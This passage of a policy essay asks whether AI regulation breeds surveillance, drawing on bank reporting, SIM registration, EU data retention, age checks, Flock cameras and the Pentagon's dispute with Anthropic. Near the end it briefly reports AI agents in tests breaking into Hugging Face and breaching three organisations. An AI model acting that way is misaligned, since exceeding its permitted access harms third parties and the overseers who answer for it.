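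Officials also widened the rules deliberately. In 1987 the Treasury made banks add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, because some people split their deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind of report, which a bank files when it suspects a crime. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. The Patriot Act of 2001 led to identity checks on new customers and extended the rules to more kinds of business.

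The same act lets police ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they hold an account for a suspect. The requests go through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects the reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 such requests, of which 58 concerned terrorism and the rest money laundering. Police weren't misusing the power, because the act had always covered money laundering. But Congress passed the act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and police now use this power mainly for crimes other than terrorism.

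Bank customers have few constitutional grounds for objecting to the government obtaining their records. In the 1970s, federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia used subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's records from two banks. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect the records, because Miller had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that usually requires federal agencies to notify the customer, but the law exempts the reports that banks must file. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of someone's phone location records, but it left the *Miller* ruling in place.

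### How useful are the reports?

According to FinCEN, banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, and officials searched the database 63.9 million times. Yet GAO found that police agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some federal agencies also download the reports into their own systems, so the share opened may be higher. In 1994, GAO's *Money Laundering* concluded that banks could file far fewer reports without harming law enforcement.

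A small share of the reports can still be valuable, since nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. Nearly all the police agencies with direct access told GAO that they used cash reports and considered them important. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, opened 11.7% of their 2025 cases because of a report filed under the act. Most of those cases began with a suspicious activity report, and only 9.2% with a cash report:

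11.7% × 9.2% ≈ 1.1% of all new cases

Cash reports can also help with cases that began in another way. In two-thirds of the IRS's new cases, the main suspect appeared in a cash report, although that doesn't show that the report helped.

The best-known estimate of the overall benefit of anti-money-laundering rules comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which finds that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide. Pol calculates that authorities recover about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021).

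Nobody can measure criminal income reliably, and Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and his findings can't be definitive. But even if criminals made only $1 trillion a year, the share recovered would still be just 0.3%. A better objection is that the amount of money confiscated is a poor measure of prevention. The rules may also deter some criminals, make laundering more expensive, or help to convict people whose money has already gone. An earlier paper by Pol, *Uncomfortable truths?*, calls the share of criminal funds seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. His estimate shows that authorities confiscate very little, but it doesn't show that the rules barely affect crime.

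The burdens are easier to see. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in a GAO review and less than 1% at the three largest, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. The rules also made it a crime to keep deposits below $10,000 to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine in ten of the IRS seizures it sampled under this rule involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

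### Wider and narrower at the same time

The banking rules are still changing. Since early 2025 FinCEN has required money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in parts of the southwest to report much smaller cash transactions. The current order covers transactions of $1,000 or more and runs until March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). In November 2026 FinCEN also proposed a rule that would expressly permit banks to ask customers about their immigration status and permission to work, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). If FinCEN adopts it, banks could also use a system designed to find criminal money to identify customers who are in the country illegally.

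But the Trump administration has dropped other requirements. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies had to tell FinCEN who owned them. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States and said it would delete information they had already submitted, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). The act is still law, so a later administration could restore the requirement. In November regulators withdrew a proposal to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

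The $10,000 threshold may rise too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was working on increases linked to how long a bank had known its customer. A required report on the thresholds was about five years late by then, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Doubling the threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by 65% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO.

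### Registering telephone users

A prepaid SIM card connects a phone to a network without a monthly contract, and in many countries customers could once buy one without showing identification. Governments began to require registration because criminals and terrorists used anonymous phones. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) reported that at least 80 countries had adopted or were considering such rules by July 2013. About 160 governments now require registration, according to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*.

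GSMA, which represents mobile operators, found no empirical evidence in 2013 that SIM card registration reduced crime, and its later reports repeat this. Its members pay for registration and lose customers because of it, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A lack of evidence also doesn't show that registration never helps to solve a crime. But governments that wanted such rules had a strong reason to publish good results. After the 2005 London bombings, police and intelligence experts in Britain considered registration and advised that it would bring no significant new benefit to investigations.

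People who want to stay anonymous can evade SIM registration by stealing a phone, using a foreign SIM card or buying one registered to somebody else. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* reports that registration in Pakistan led to a black market and more identity fraud. Honest users can lose service if they have no documents or miss a deadline. Rwanda cut off more than 485,000 SIM cards after extending its deadline several times.

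Mexico has tried registering mobile phone users three times. The first law took effect in 2009, and the senate repealed it three years later. GSMA lists among the senate's reasons a 40% rise in daily recorded extortion calls and an 8% rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. These figures gave legislators no sign that registration was working, though they don't show that it caused more crime, since violence was rising in Mexico anyway. The database had also leaked and gone on sale on the black market, according to Biometric Update's *Mexico's national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances*.

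In 2021 Mexico passed a more intrusive law. *Voto Concurrente*, by González, one of the judges who later heard the case, describes a central database that would have held each mobile phone user's name, nationality, identity numbers, address and biometric data. Mexico's Supreme Court declared the scheme unconstitutional before it began operating (SCJN, 2022). El Cronista's *Adiós registro de usuarios de telefonía móvil* explains that the judges found it would have put sensitive information about millions of people in one place without adequate security or any assurance that crime would fall.

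The third version began in January 2026 and avoids some of these faults. Telephone companies hold the records themselves, and they are not allowed to keep biometric data, photographs or copies of identity documents. They had linked about 100 million lines to named users by 2 November 2026, or 83% of the government's target, according to Infobae's *México supera los 100 millones de líneas celulares vinculadas a su titular* (2026). The government had extended the deadline from 30 June to the end of December because too few people had registered (Infobae's *Registro de celular con CURP* (2026)). Companies suspend unregistered lines, except for emergency calls, until the user registers.

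The regulator estimated that the system would cost operators more than 4 billion pesos, almost all of it for checking identities, according to Expansión's *No importa si llevas años con tu número, debes registrarlo* (2025). That is about 34 pesos for each of the 120 million targeted lines. The aim is again to reduce extortion and fraud, but the regulator's November progress report contained no results on either crime.

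### Europe's communications records

SIM registration lets the authorities identify who owns a number. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union went further with its Data Retention Directive of 2006. Telephone and internet companies had to keep records of every customer's phone and internet use for between six months and two years, depending on the country. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from roughly where, but not what they had said.

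These details can reveal a lot about a person's life. Malte Spitz, a German Green politician, obtained six months of his own records from Deutsche Telekom and let the newspaper Die Zeit publish them in 2011. The more than 35,000 entries showed readers his train journeys and where he spent the night.

The directive was meant for serious crime, but it let each country decide what counted as serious. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation reported about two million requests for data a year across the EU, with fewer than a hundred in Cyprus and over a million in Poland. These differences probably reflect how each country counted and authorised requests more than how much serious crime it had.

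Germany's constitutional court struck down the national data retention law in March 2010, two years after it took effect, which allowed researchers to test whether retention helped police solve crimes. The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law compared clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes for which police identify a suspect) with and without retention, and found no evidence that losing the data had lowered them. Switzerland had required retention for years, but its police didn't consistently solve more crimes than Germany's.

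This is useful evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small one. Germany recorded about six million crimes a year, so if police had used retained data to solve 6,000 more cases, the overall clearance rate would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point, which ordinary changes from year to year would easily hide. The institute also looked at particular types of crime, but it had little data from after the ruling. Police and prosecutors told its researchers that in some cases they could have used the records they no longer had.

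The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and others. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. They also objected that it set no clear limits on who could see the data, required no approval from a court or independent body before access, and didn't require companies to store the data inside the EU.

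### What national governments did next

The judgment didn't automatically cancel the national laws that implemented the directive. Courts in several countries, including Austria and the Netherlands, soon struck down their countries' laws. Britain's Parliament instead passed a replacement law in four days in July 2014, and in 2016 it widened the record-keeping duty to cover the internet services each customer connects to.

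The Court of Justice ruled in December 2016 that EU law also barred countries from requiring general data retention for ordinary crime-fighting. Governments kept asking for exceptions, and in 2020 the court granted some. A country facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited period, and France has since renewed such an order every year. The court also allowed general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to fight serious crime.

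The EU first required companies to keep communications records after terrorist bombings. Within twenty years, in 2024, its highest court let French authorities use some of these records, IP addresses, to identify people suspected of illegally sharing films and music, under certain conditions. By then, however, much of Europe no longer had the broadest retention duties, and the German coalition government formed in 2025 planned to require companies to keep only IP addresses, for three months.

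### Age checks on adult websites

In January 2023 Louisiana became the first American state to make pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. Three years later 25 states had such laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to see how people responded. They registered their method in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic" comparison state, a weighted average of states without one whose earlier searches had followed a similar pattern. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the law passed:

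effect = searches in the state − Σ (weight × searches in each comparison state)

Lang and colleagues found that three months after the age-check laws passed, searches for the largest website that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest one that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) had risen by 23.6%. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server in another place, so a person in Texas can appear to be in a state or country without age checks.

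These figures are good evidence that some people avoided the checks, but they don't show how many were children. Google Trends measures searches, not visits, and can't distinguish a 15-year-old from an adult who doesn't want to upload a driving licence. The word "complied" can also mislead, because Pornhub blocked visitors from many of these states instead of checking their ages. The laws may have kept some children away from pornography while sending others to websites with fewer safeguards.

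Britain's Online Safety Act required websites to introduce strong age checks from 25 July 2025. According to Ofcom, the regulator, the number of people using VPN apps each day more than doubled to nearly 1.5 million, then fell to about a million. Pornhub's owner said its British traffic had dropped by 77%. Some of the lost visitors had probably switched to VPNs, and others to websites that ignored the law.

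Websites do little to stop visitors from using VPNs to avoid age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites in Europe and found only one that appeared to detect and block VPNs. Two others checked ages regardless of where the visitor appeared to be. Evasion has led to calls for wider rules, and in January 2026 the House of Lords voted to stop VPN companies from serving children. To comply with such a rule, the companies would have to check the ages of adults who use VPNs to protect their privacy.

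Legislators have also proposed age checks for other products. The digital-rights group EFF reports bills that would require identification for skincare products in California and diet supplements in Washington State. These bills show that some legislators now see age checks as a general tool.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an attacker had got into a system used for its customer support and might have seen photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent them in to appeal against decisions about their age. The hackers claimed to have many more, which Discord denied. Discord already had a minimum age and an appeals process before the new laws, so the breach wasn't purely a result of them. But more age checks mean more disputed results, and somebody has to look at a document to settle them, so a company that deletes documents after every automated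 check can still collect thousands through appeals.

### Which rules lasted?

| Rule | Original scope | Later scope | Measured benefit | Measured harm | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reports | Cash transactions above $10,000 | Suspicious transactions, identity checks and more businesses | Reports start 11.7% of IRS criminal cases | Compliance costs; seizures of legal money | Limits on seizures; end of ownership reports for US companies |
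| Mexican phone registration | Names of phone users | Biometric data in the 2021 law, since dropped | None found for the first registry | Leaked database; suspended lines | Repealed after three years; second law annulled; third in force |
| EU data retention | Phone and internet records, for serious crime | Website connections in Britain; copyright cases in France | No visible change in German clearance rates | Detailed records of people not suspected of any crime | Annulled in 2014; partly restored |
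| Age checks | Adult websites in Louisiana | 25 states, with proposals for other products | Fewer searches for the largest compliant site | More searches for a non-compliant site; risk of leaked documents | None for the Texas law, which the Supreme Court upheld |

Evidence about whether a rule worked had little effect on whether governments kept it. Mexico repealed its first registry because it had failed, then passed laws for two more. American states kept adopting age checks after researchers found that people were avoiding them.

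Constitutional law mattered more. European and Mexican judges treated collecting data about everybody as a harm even if nobody misused it. In the United States, the *Miller* ruling largely ruled out that argument for bank records. Rules also seem to last longer when agencies depend on the data. FinCEN's search tool serves 464 agencies, and any of them might object to a higher threshold.

Resistance to a rule may also depend on who has to do the filing or registering. Banks file cash reports without involving the customer much, so few people think about them. Business owners had to file the ownership reports themselves, and they sued and lobbied until the government exempted most of them. Mexico's government had to move its deadline when millions of phone users didn't register.

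Identity checks on cloud customers, such as those in California's vetoed SB 1047, would work much like the banking rules, with companies collecting records that officials could request later. The threshold would also be a fixed number, and its reach could expand much faster than that of the $10,000 limit. If the price of computing keeps falling by 30% a year, a fixed amount of computation will cost about an eighth as much in six years. Inflation took more than fifty years to reduce the real value of the cash threshold by the same proportion. Legislators could avoid this by making the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it, or by covering only the largest customers. The customers would mostly be companies with lawyers, which are better able to resist than the buyer of a prepaid phone.

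Chatbot companies that estimate ages and ask for documents when the estimate is wrong face the same problem with appeals as Discord. Their screening for dangerous requests is more like a bank's search for suspicious transactions. Banks risk a large fine if they fail to report a criminal but very little if they report an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. If a law punished AI companies for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, they would probably report too much as well.

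American chatbot users may be better protected from government searches than bank customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of messages, and judges may well apply the same rule to chatbot conversations. A warrant requirement would limit what police can demand, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing to report a user.

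## Would less AI regulation mean less surveillance?

If a government repealed a rule that requires monitoring, such as a bank's duty to report cash transactions, that monitoring could stop. But some AI rules restrict what police and companies may do with AI, and repealing those would permit more surveillance. Governments can also monitor people under laws that have nothing to do with AI safety.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

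The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, much as the American state laws do. Article 5 bans several forms of surveillance. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

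| Banned use | What remains legal |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Software that supports a human assessment of facts linked to a crime; predictions about places |
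| Building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection |
| Detecting emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |

Police can use live facial recognition under the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act does not ban using facial recognition to search recorded footage, but it treats this as "high-risk", which brings additional duties.

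One of these duties is to keep logs for at least six months. For facial recognition, the log must record the time of each search, the database police used, the images that produced a match, and who checked the result. Regulators can demand a high-risk system's documents and training data, and sometimes its source code. The Act creates new records about people, as critics of regulation would expect. But the same records identify the officers who ran a search, and a court would have trouble discovering an illegal search without them.

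The Act's largest gap is its exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, including by private contractors. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI in ways that the Act forbids for the police.

Civil-liberties groups also object to the exceptions for police. When negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights complained that it took steps to legalise live facial recognition across the EU. She is concerned that a government with no law on the subject can now copy the Act's list of approved purposes. The Act does not itself authorise any police use, and countries may adopt tighter rules. But the bans have not deterred every government. Six weeks after they took effect, Hungary passed a law letting police use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited gatherings, including Pride marches.

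Most of the high-risk duties, including logging, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as police facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers intended the delay to help businesses, but it also gives police another 16 months without the logging duty, so in this case lighter AI regulation means weaker checks on surveillance.

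This doesn't refute Togelius or Howard, who oppose rules on developing AI but accept rules on its use. The EU could repeal the duties it places on model developers and keep every ban in Article 5.

### Number plates without a national rule

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The private company Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that read the number plate of every passing car and record the time and place. EFF puts the network at more than 80,000 cameras. Flock serves thousands of police agencies and lets them share records. Coin Center's *Flock is different* likens this to a quasi-national surveillance effort.

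Matthew Cavedon and Bondank (2026) argue in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock promised to read number plates but built a system that can track dissenters. They write for the libertarian Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation. Another Cato commentary reports that officers around the country have faced investigation or prosecution for using location databases to stalk former partners and harass private citizens. According to EFF, people have also used Flock's network to share data illegally with immigration authorities and to search for someone who had self-administered an abortion.

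The ACLU is more worried about a newer Flock feature that analyses driving patterns and flags those it classifies as suspicious. Police generally used to look up a car only if they were already interested in it, but now a flag can prompt that interest.

Some states do limit how long the data can be kept, but the limits vary widely. The limit is three minutes in New Hampshire, except for vehicles on a list such as stolen cars, and 30 months in Georgia, according to a presentation published by the New Mexico Legislature. Flock now recommends seven days, and a company representative quoted in EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) accepts that police should need an active case number to search the data. EFF wants police to need a warrant for past records, and points out that nothing prevents Flock from reversing a voluntary reform.

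Public opposition has had some effect. *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts and that Congress is considering funding cuts. Representative Tim Burchett, a Republican, has introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using such systems.

AI safety rules caused none of this, but it supports the critics' worry about function creep. Number plates became a means of mass tracking once cameras that could read them were cheap and few laws limited the cameras' use. A chip register could also become a tracking tool if there were no limits on who may search it, though it would mostly track companies' property.

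### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from government work after the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. These limits were contractual, with no technical enforcement, and Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

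In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf and explained why a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them automatically into a detailed picture of anybody's life. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for such purchases,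 but it never became law.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute is not evidence that the military was spying on Americans with Claude. There is also a reasonable case for the Pentagon's position. Voters didn't choose Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do, and Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

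In response, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She didn't believe officials feared sabotage, because the department kept negotiating a contract right after announcing the ban. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system.

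In the Washington case, a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The law behind the designation covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that only its conduct mattered (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

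Lin's order still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

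The administration did all of this without an AI safety law. It used its power as a customer and two laws on supply-chain security, and it threatened to use a third law, which dates from the Korean War. The only specific limit on using Claude for mass surveillance was a contract clause, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the issue. A statute against such surveillance would have applied no matter which supplier he chose.

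### Would a disaster bring harsher rules?

Some supporters of early regulation think the realistic alternative is later regulation. They argue that if governments do nothing until AI causes a disaster, frightened legislators will adopt harsher, less carefully designed rules. Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten makes a milder version of this argument. He notes that even Plan A doesn't expect governments to consider its proposal seriously before 2028 or 2029. Its goal until then is to have a plan ready and take small steps that governments could reverse.

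The usual example of a law passed in a crisis is the Patriot Act, which also brought in identity checks for bank customers and restrictions on who may handle dangerous pathogens. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House approved the final bill one day after its introduction, and only one senator voted against it. One part, Section 215, dealt with the records that companies hold about their customers:

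- In 1998 Congress had let the FBI obtain records about suspected foreign agents from four kinds of business, including hotels and car-rental firms.
- In 2001 Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone, and the FBI no longer had to suspect the person whose records it wanted.
- In 2006 a secret court accepted Section 215 as the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The National Security Agency had been doing this since 2001 on the president's authority alone.
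- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme. A federal oversight board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.
- In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let Section 215 expire.

This history supports the claim that legislators act hastily in a crisis, and that surveillance powers can then last for many years. It doesn't show that passing narrower rules earlier prevents this. Congress found the 1998 rule insufficient in 2001 and widened it. Similarly, the 1996 rules on pathogens didn't prevent much stricter ones after the anthrax letters.

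Early rules are therefore most likely to reduce surveillance if they make the disaster itself less likely. Suppose a disaster would lead to 100 units of surveillance and has a 30% chance of happening without early rules. The expected amount is 30 units. If early rules bring 10 units of their own, they reduce the expected total only if they cut the chance of disaster below 20%:

10 + (0.20 × 100) = 30

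But if the early rules leave registers and agencies that let a post-disaster government impose 125 units of surveillance instead of 100, the chance of a disaster has to fall below 16%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure surveillance this precisely, but they show why someone who doubts that AI safety rules prevent disasters won't find the crisis argument persuasive.

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of how such powers accumulate in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that governments expand in wars and depressions and shrink afterwards, but not to the size they would otherwise have been. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new powers defend them, and the public gets used to them, so government is already larger when the next crisis begins.

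The Defense Production Act fits this account well. Congress passed it in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War and has renewed it many times. In 2023 President Biden used it to require reports on large AI training runs. In 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a company's safeguards. A later government with different aims could similarly use an AI law that was passed for a good reason.

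Higgs's theory doesn't clearly favour waiting, though. If crises are the main cause of growth in government power, someone who fears that growth has a strong reason to prevent crises. Government power can also shrink more after a crisis than the ratchet suggests. Section 215 of the Patriot Act has expired, although the act's identity checks for bank customers remain.

AI security incidents in the summer of 2026 were a milder test. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies, but according to Axios it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 29 September six technology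 companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

These responses were aimed at companies and were fairly mild. The same administration's November export rule on remote access to AI chips was much stricter, but it mainly concerned China. However, nobody died in the July attacks. Within weeks of the shooting in Canada, a minister pressed OpenAI to report more users to the police. An AI disaster with many deaths would probably create more pressure to monitor people than attacks that only hack companies.

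### Who would hold the power?

Plan A also argues that an unregulated race could leave one company or government with enough power to watch everybody. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same team, had one ending in which AI systems took control from humans and another in which a small group of people ruled the world. Alexander explains how the second could happen. One company wins the AI race, as Google won internet search. Because its product can do most human work, the company collects much of the income that now goes to workers. Its government then either merges with it gradually or seizes it. If the winner recorded everything people asked its AI, they would have no comparable AI to switch to.

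Plan A is meant to prevent this by holding the leaders back while others catch up. It would also limit the gap between the models that AI companies' employees use and those available to the public. Even the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports that provision. A Plan A co-author replied in the AI Futures Project discussion that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans would concentrate power at least as much as the safety proposals that critics fear.

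Another participant in that discussion thought any such plan would fail. He argued that for every plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that keeps it with whoever carries out the plan. The governments and companies in charge would do the negotiating, and they would always prefer the second. He considered a complete shutdown of AI development the only way to avoid this. His argument is too strong, because it would also rule out constitutions and independent courts, which governments have sometimes accepted. But it does mean that the provisions for spreading power need someone outside the deal to defend them.

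Alexander doubts that customers could in practice choose an AI from another country, as Plan A requires. He says foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users. Ten companies in several countries would offer little protection to someone whose government allowed access to only two of them. Technically skilled users could get around the block, though, as visitors to adult websites do.

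The Anthropic dispute shows how a government might use a licence to threaten a company. Anthropic didn't need a licence, so although the administration could take away its government contracts and frighten its other customers, the company could continue selling Claude to the public. If Anthropic had needed a federal licence to train or release its models, officials could have threatened its whole business. The courts might not have intervened quickly, since Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban. An independent licensing body with published criteria would make such threats harder, though not impossible.

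How much this danger matters depends on whether the race would produce a single winner. If several companies stay close together, a licence could give the government more control over AI than any of them would have had. But if one company pulls far ahead, its customers will have little protection unless a public authority oversees it. Governments can limit the risk from licensing by requiring reports without requiring permission. California's SB 53 does this, so a developer that offends the governor can still release its next model.
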